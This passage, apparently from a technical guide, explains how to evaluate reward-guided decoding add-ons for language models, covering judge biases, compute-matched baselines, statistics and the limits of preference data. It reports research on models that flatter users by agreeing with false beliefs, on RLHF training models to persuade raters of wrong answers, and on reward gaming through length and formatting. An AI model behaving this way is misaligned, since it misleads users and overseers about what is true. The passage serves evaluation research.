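The shaped version scored higher in all three comparisons, so its advantage isn't limited to the reward model that guided it. But the advantage is small. If the evaluators were calibrated and the gap were the same on every prompt, the shaped version would be preferred about 55%, 58% and 51% of the time. Wang and colleagues give no standard errors, and a difference of 0.06 could easily be noise.

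The results also omit the unsteered base model. They support the claim that shaping the reward is better than leaving it unshaped, but they don't show whether either version beats the base model in the second judge's scores. A developer needs to know that before using the add-on.

To explain why one difference was so much smaller, Wang and colleagues measured how often the reward models ranked responses differently. Qwen3-8B generated ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and the reward models ranked them. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40.3% of pairs differently and ranked the same response first for 19.7% of prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama ordered 31.0% of pairs differently and ranked the same response first for 35.7% of prompts. On average, two random rankings would order 50% of pairs differently and rank the same response first for 10% of prompts.

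The researchers suggest that a gain carries over less well when the two models' preferences differ more. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the 0.31 and 0.06 come from different add-ons and from judges with different reward scales. The researchers attribute the difference in preferences to different training data and annotators. Base models may matter too, since UltraRM and Skywork-Llama both come from the Llama family.

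Two reward models can agree and both be wrong. If each ranks 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of pairs and are both wrong on 9%. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 30%. When a second reward model also shows the gain measured by the guide, that result is most informative if the developer knows that the two models often disagree on ordinary text.

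### Controlling a language-model judge

Language-model judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the add-on's response always comes first, the add-on gets a 60% win rate without being any better. Wang and colleagues randomised the order for GPT-4, which cancels the bias on average but leaves it in individual verdicts. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their judge, PaLM 2-Large, in both orders on every prompt, sampling eight verdicts per order and taking the majority. Running both orders takes more judge calls, but it also shows how often the verdict depends on position, and a developer can count those cases as ties.

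Style is harder to control. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give two example answers about why leaves change colour. One is short and correct, while the other is longer, uses bold text and includes an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a public reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher.

FsfairX ranked 95.1% of benchmark pairs correctly when the better response was longer, but only 77.9% when it was shorter. Its accuracy was 90.8% when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. An add-on guided by such a model could raise its score by producing longer text with more exclamation marks, and a judge with the same biases would also show a gain.

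Length control is meant to remove one of these effects. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Shinoda and colleagues report a case where length control reverses the result. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences from a small reward model, once with its ordinary rewards and once with a length penalty. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each system's answers against answers GPT-4 Turbo had written itself.

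| Reward used to label the training pairs | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| Reward with a length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |

The first system scores about 7 points higher on the raw measure and about 7 points lower on the length-controlled one. Neither measure is automatically right, because some questions need long answers and length control can remove part of a real improvement along with the bias. Reporting both, with the average answer length, shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

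A judge may also favour text that resembles its own output. This bias matters less when the add-on and the baseline use the same base model, but it can distort comparisons between different base models.

### A fair baseline

The unsteered base model is a necessary baseline, but it is easy to beat because the add-on uses more computation. Best-of-n is a natural second baseline because it uses extra computation in the simplest way. The number of samples should be set so that both systems use about the same amount of computation.

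For each new token, ARGS with ten candidates runs the base model once and the reward model ten times. If the models are the same size and the software reuses earlier calculations, a 128-token response takes 11 × 128 = 1,408 token evaluations. Best-of-n takes 128 evaluations to write each sample and 128 to score it, so it can write and score five samples with the same amount of computation. If the software instead reruns the reward model on the whole text for every candidate, ARGS uses as much computation as about 320 best-of-n samples. These estimates ignore the prompt. A developer should also report measured time, because best-of-n can write its samples in parallel.

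AAD runs two language models for every token, so Berdoz and colleagues treat best-of-2 as the baseline with matching computation. On Skywork, best-of-n matched AAD with four samples, which takes about twice the computation. On Argilla's data and Nectar, it did not match AAD even with 50 samples. In some of these tests, the oracle both chose the best-of-n response and scored it, which favors best-of-n and makes AAD's results more impressive.

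A baseline with the right budget can still have poor settings. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that begin with a fully masked response and fill in tokens over many steps. The add-on, EntRGi, uses gradients from a reward model to adjust the token probabilities at each step. The paper compares EntRGi with best-of-4 on prompts from RewardBench 2, scoring the responses with both the guiding reward and an outside judge, LMUnit.

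| Sampling temperature | Guiding reward: best-of-4 | Guiding reward: EntRGi | LMUnit: best-of-4 | LMUnit: EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 3.07 | 3.74 | 4.22 |
| 0.7 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 4.25 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the four samples are probably so similar that best-of-4 gains little by choosing among them. Raising the temperature to 0.7 cuts EntRGi's lead from 2.89 to 0.92 in guiding reward and from 0.48 to 0.10 on LMUnit. The lower-temperature results alone would have made the add-on look far better than it is. On RM-Bench, another set of prompts, the guiding reward at 0.7 rose by 0.59, while LMUnit rose by 0.02, which is within the reported error. EntRGi also returns the best of four responses here, but it uses more computation than best-of-4 because each response needs extra gradient calculations. Tejaswi and colleagues examine that trade-off separately.

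Comparing systems at equal KL divergence shows instead whether the add-on improves responses more for the same departure from the base model. The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence gives an upper bound that is normally a good estimate. By that formula, a sampling add-on with a KL divergence of 3 should be compared with best-of-n using about 54 samples. At much higher KL divergences, the matching number of samples is rarely practical, so a developer can reduce the add-on's strength and compare the two at a lower KL divergence.

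An add-on may improve the text more than best-of-n does for the same computation, but less for the same KL divergence from the base model. It would then be an efficient way to get a modest improvement. Someone choosing a system to deploy will usually care more about computation.

### A worked evaluation

The following numbers are invented. A developer compares an add-on with the unsteered base model on 300 new prompts. Two reward models score the responses, and the second is built on a different base model and trained on different preference data. Human raters see each pair of responses in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and may call a tie.

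| Judge | Result | Preference for the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward model | Average gap of 1.10 | 75% predicted |
| Second reward model | Average gap of 0.40 | 60% predicted |
| Human raters | 45% wins, 20% ties, 35% losses | 55%, with a tie as half a win |

The predictions are approximate because they assume the average gap for every prompt, but the estimated benefit clearly shrinks as the judge becomes more independent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20, less than a fifth of the guide's figure.

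In the human evaluation, the add-on had 135 wins, 60 ties and 105 losses against the base model, a lead of 10 percentage points. Scoring each win as 1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1 gives a variance of 0.45 + 0.35 − 0.10² = 0.79 per verdict and a standard error of √(0.79/300) ≈ 0.051 for the average. The 95% interval is therefore about 10 ± 10.1 points, which just includes zero. The add-on is probably better than the base model, but the data don't rule out that there is no difference, which would be hidden by quoting only the win–tie rate of 65%.

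Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. With 1,200 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. Having more people rate the original 300 pairs would reduce noise in the verdicts but would not show whether the result holds on other prompts. The developer should choose the larger sample size in advance, because adding prompts until the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely.

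If the intervals around both gaps exclude zero, the developer may claim from 300 prompts that the add-on reliably raises the score from the reward model that guided decoding, and that a second reward model also scores the text higher. The claim about human preference has to be weaker, because raters chose the add-on's response in 45% of comparisons and the base model's in 35%, and the uncertainty on that 10-point difference is also about 10 points. The results don't support a claim that people prefer the add-on 75% of the time. They also don't show that the add-on is worth its extra compute, because the raters never compared it with best-of-n using the same amount of compute.

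## What preference scores leave out of alignment

If a reward model predicted its annotators' judgements perfectly, even on steered text, optimising against it would not exploit reward-model errors. The average reward would still reflect the annotators' own mistakes. It would also combine the preferences of people who want different things into one number, and many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster in that average.

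### Agreement that annotators reward

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Annotators encourage it if they prefer an answer that confirms a false belief, perhaps because the answer seems kinder or they share the belief. FsfairX's high score for the well-formatted false answer about autumn leaves is a different problem, because Shinoda and colleagues expect skilled annotators to reject that answer.

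Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though more truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

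Another test used 266 misconceptions to compare persuasive agreement with two kinds of correction, one bare and one that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples, so the test shows how well judges resist very persuasive text, not how often ordinary answers fool them.

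However, agreeing with the user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded both how strongly responses agreed with a user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. They used HH-RLHF, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

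| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured agreement more when the user was right. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims, which is the pattern that should worry a developer. A language model did the grading, but its grades matched those of the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test examples.

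The Chatbot Arena result fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). If the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, that person probably shares any mistake in the prompt and will reward agreement with it. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that better reward modelling can't remove the bias towards agreement. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and annotators favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds, a perfectly fitted reward model gives agreement a higher average reward, and weak steering makes it more common. For example, suppose a base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and 70% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer. The reward model then scores that answer log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. At a reward strength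 of 2, steering multiplies the odds of agreement by about 5.4, which raises its share from 20% to 58%. This also raises the average reward, and it happens without any error in the reward model.

One experiment used factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Some of this bias may come from flaws in the reward models rather than from the annotators.

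The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 20%. But the system would need to reliably detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and steering could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

### Answers that convince without being correct

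Annotators can also approve a wrong answer because the argument for it looks sound. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes this more common. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

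| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so by these figures training mostly taught the models to persuade.

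*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models did not receive the stories at all. Under those conditions, training could still reward plausible arguments but hardly correct answers.

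Chandna and colleagues reran the first setting with the full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole original pattern.

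The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary preference training does. They are more relevant to an add-on whose reward model lacks the evidence for an answer. For example, if a system answers questions about a contract but its reward model sees only the question and the answer, steering can favour a confident misreading.

Judges may not use the evidence they have. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) cites earlier findings that crowd workers often choose by surface properties such as conciseness, while experts give more weight to factuality. Kim and Seo also trained a language model on a formula that multiplied a response's length, lack of repetition and relevance to the question, but did not check whether the response was true. As the model's score on the formula rose during training, so did its score from a separate 34-billion-parameter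 reward model, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86.

A developer can test whether the add-on makes wrong answers more persuasive by using questions with known answers. Raters judge the model's answers under realistic time limits, and the developer compares how often they approve wrong ones with the add-on off and on. The developer needs to measure accuracy separately, because approval can rise while accuracy stays flat.

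### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of users always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. A reward model trained on their pooled choices learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of A. If the base model gives each answer half the time, a reward strength of 5 has this effect, with B's reward set to zero:

| | Base model | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are A | 50% | 88% |
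| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Majority users who get their preferred answer | 50% | 88% |
| Minority users who get their preferred answer | 50% | 12% |

Human evaluation might not reveal the problem. If raters come from the same population, the steered system's win rate is about 54%, counting ties as half a win, which looks like a modest success. Reporting the win rate separately for each group would show that one group gained and the other lost.

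The 60% figure could also mean that every user is undecided and picks A with probability 0.6. A Bradley–Terry model would learn the same score gap in both cases. A developer can distinguish the two cases by asking the same people again later. Users with fixed preferences would repeat their choice every time, while undecided users would repeat it 52% of the time.

This check matters because some recorded choices may not reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often form an opinion on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the pooled label can depend on which annotators a developer keeps.

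*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as which group an annotator belongs to. It proposes learning a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single reward.

A third answer, C, shows how this can help. The majority ranks the answers A, C, B, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. In the pooled data, A beats C, C beats B and A beats B, each 60% of the time. A single reward per answer can't fit this pattern, because the first two results would then imply that A beats B 69% of the time.

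Score distributions can fit a pattern in which A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each 60% of the time. Let A score +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, let B have the reverse probabilities, and let C always score 0. These distributions produce all three 60% rates if the scores are independent and a tie counts as half a win. The wide spreads also identify A and B as divisive, so a cautious decoder could choose C, which never scores below 0. A decoder that maximised the single reward would choose A.

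Another option is to stop pooling users' preferences and adapt a frozen model to one user, as *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does with a decoding-time add-on. *Drift* instructs a small language model to be emotional, concise, technical and so on, and measures how much each instruction raises the probability of the responses the user preferred, compared with those the user rejected. The instructions that best separate the two sets get the largest weights. During decoding, the add-on takes the changes each instruction makes to the small model's token scores, weights them, and adds them to the frozen model's scores.

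With 50 examples, Drift ranked 70% of test pairs correctly and outperformed a reward model trained on 500. The evidence from real people is thin because it covers only six users. Most of the data came from synthetic users whose choices GPT-4 supplied. The team trained reward models on those choices to evaluate the generated text.

Personalisation can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite misplaced agreement. Adding a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Drift changes token scores rather than the prompt, so it could affect sycophancy differently, but a developer of a personalised add-on should measure the effect.

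### Rare harms behind a higher average

If an add-on raises the reward of 99% of responses by 0.3 and lowers the other 1% by 10, the average still rises by 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.2. The harm doesn't show in the win rate either, because with a calibrated reward model, people would prefer the add-on's response in about 57% of comparisons.

A tail statistic measures the worst results instead of the typical one. Here the average change is −10 over the worst 1% of responses and −1.76 over the worst 5%. With 300 prompts, the worst 1% is only three responses, so the estimate is noisy, but someone can easily read all three.

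A small test can also miss the harm. If one response in 100 is harmful, a sample of 300 independent responses has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the rate is one in 1,000, that chance is 74%. As a rule of thumb, if none of n responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 responses, none of them harmful.

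Testers need fewer responses to find problems when they use adversarial prompts, which they write to provoke failures. These prompts are especially important for testing an add-on because steering can undo a base model's refusals. Suppose the base model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the reward is 3 points higher for complying than for refusing because annotators judged only helpfulness. At a reward strength of 1.5, the add-on would raise the compliance rate to 48%, which tests on ordinary prompts wouldn't show. The failure rate on adversarial prompts doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

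Tail statistics based on reward don't detect harms that annotators overlook, such as a plausible but dangerous drug dose. They also don't measure how severe a harm is, because preference labels don't record it. A developer therefore needs separate safety measures, such as specialists' counts of dangerous answers, and a maximum acceptable rate of such answers set before the test. The same test should record refusals of harmless requests, because a system that refused every request would give no dangerous answers.

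The choice of prompts determines which harms an evaluation can detect. Proxy-RLHF excluded safety-related prompts from its test set, so its higher average reward is evidence only about ordinary requests.

### The case for preference data

Preferences remain useful because helpfulness has no simple objective measure, and people can compare two answers without agreeing on a definition of it. They often choose the better answer. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers usually preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake and explained why to one that persuasively agreed with the mistake. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model also reduced sycophancy in a model prompted to be sycophantic.

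The reduction was limited on the hardest misconceptions, where about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic with 4,096 samples, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses. Chandna and colleagues' rerun is more encouraging, because a reward model trained on general preferences helped raise accuracy by 23 percentage points once its input included the story.

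Annotators can judge safety as well as helpfulness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how, in 2022, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, while DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Keeping safety judgements separate from general preference lets a developer see when a model becomes more helpful but less safe.

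How developers collect preferences also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers recruit representative annotators and check whether a dataset rewards agreement where users need correction. The near-zero overall result for Community Alignment suggests that a strong preference for agreement isn't inevitable.

### Where an add-on's result applies

Any improvement from an add-on lasts only while the add-on runs. If a service switches it off to save time, or someone runs the base model's weights directly, the original behaviour returns. This makes an add-on easy to remove when it causes trouble, but a developer has to separately test any fallback mode that runs without it.

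The base model may already be sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether sycophancy exists before preference training. An earlier study found it in pretrained models, but a later test did not find it in OpenAI's base models. Measuring sycophancy in the chosen base model is safer than assuming either result.

The same reward can also have very different effects on different base models. In the earlier example, steering raised agreement with a false belief from 20% to 58%. The same reward gap and reward strength would raise agreement from 1% to about 5% in one base model, and from 50% to 84% in another.

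Results also depend on the decoding settings and on the text that precedes a request. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, inappropriate agreement rose when the context included a conversation that revealed a user's personality, even if the conversation came from a different user. Long analytical text that revealed no personality slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. An evaluation with only isolated questions would miss these effects, so an add-on for a personal assistant needs testing with the profiles and conversation histories the assistant will receive.
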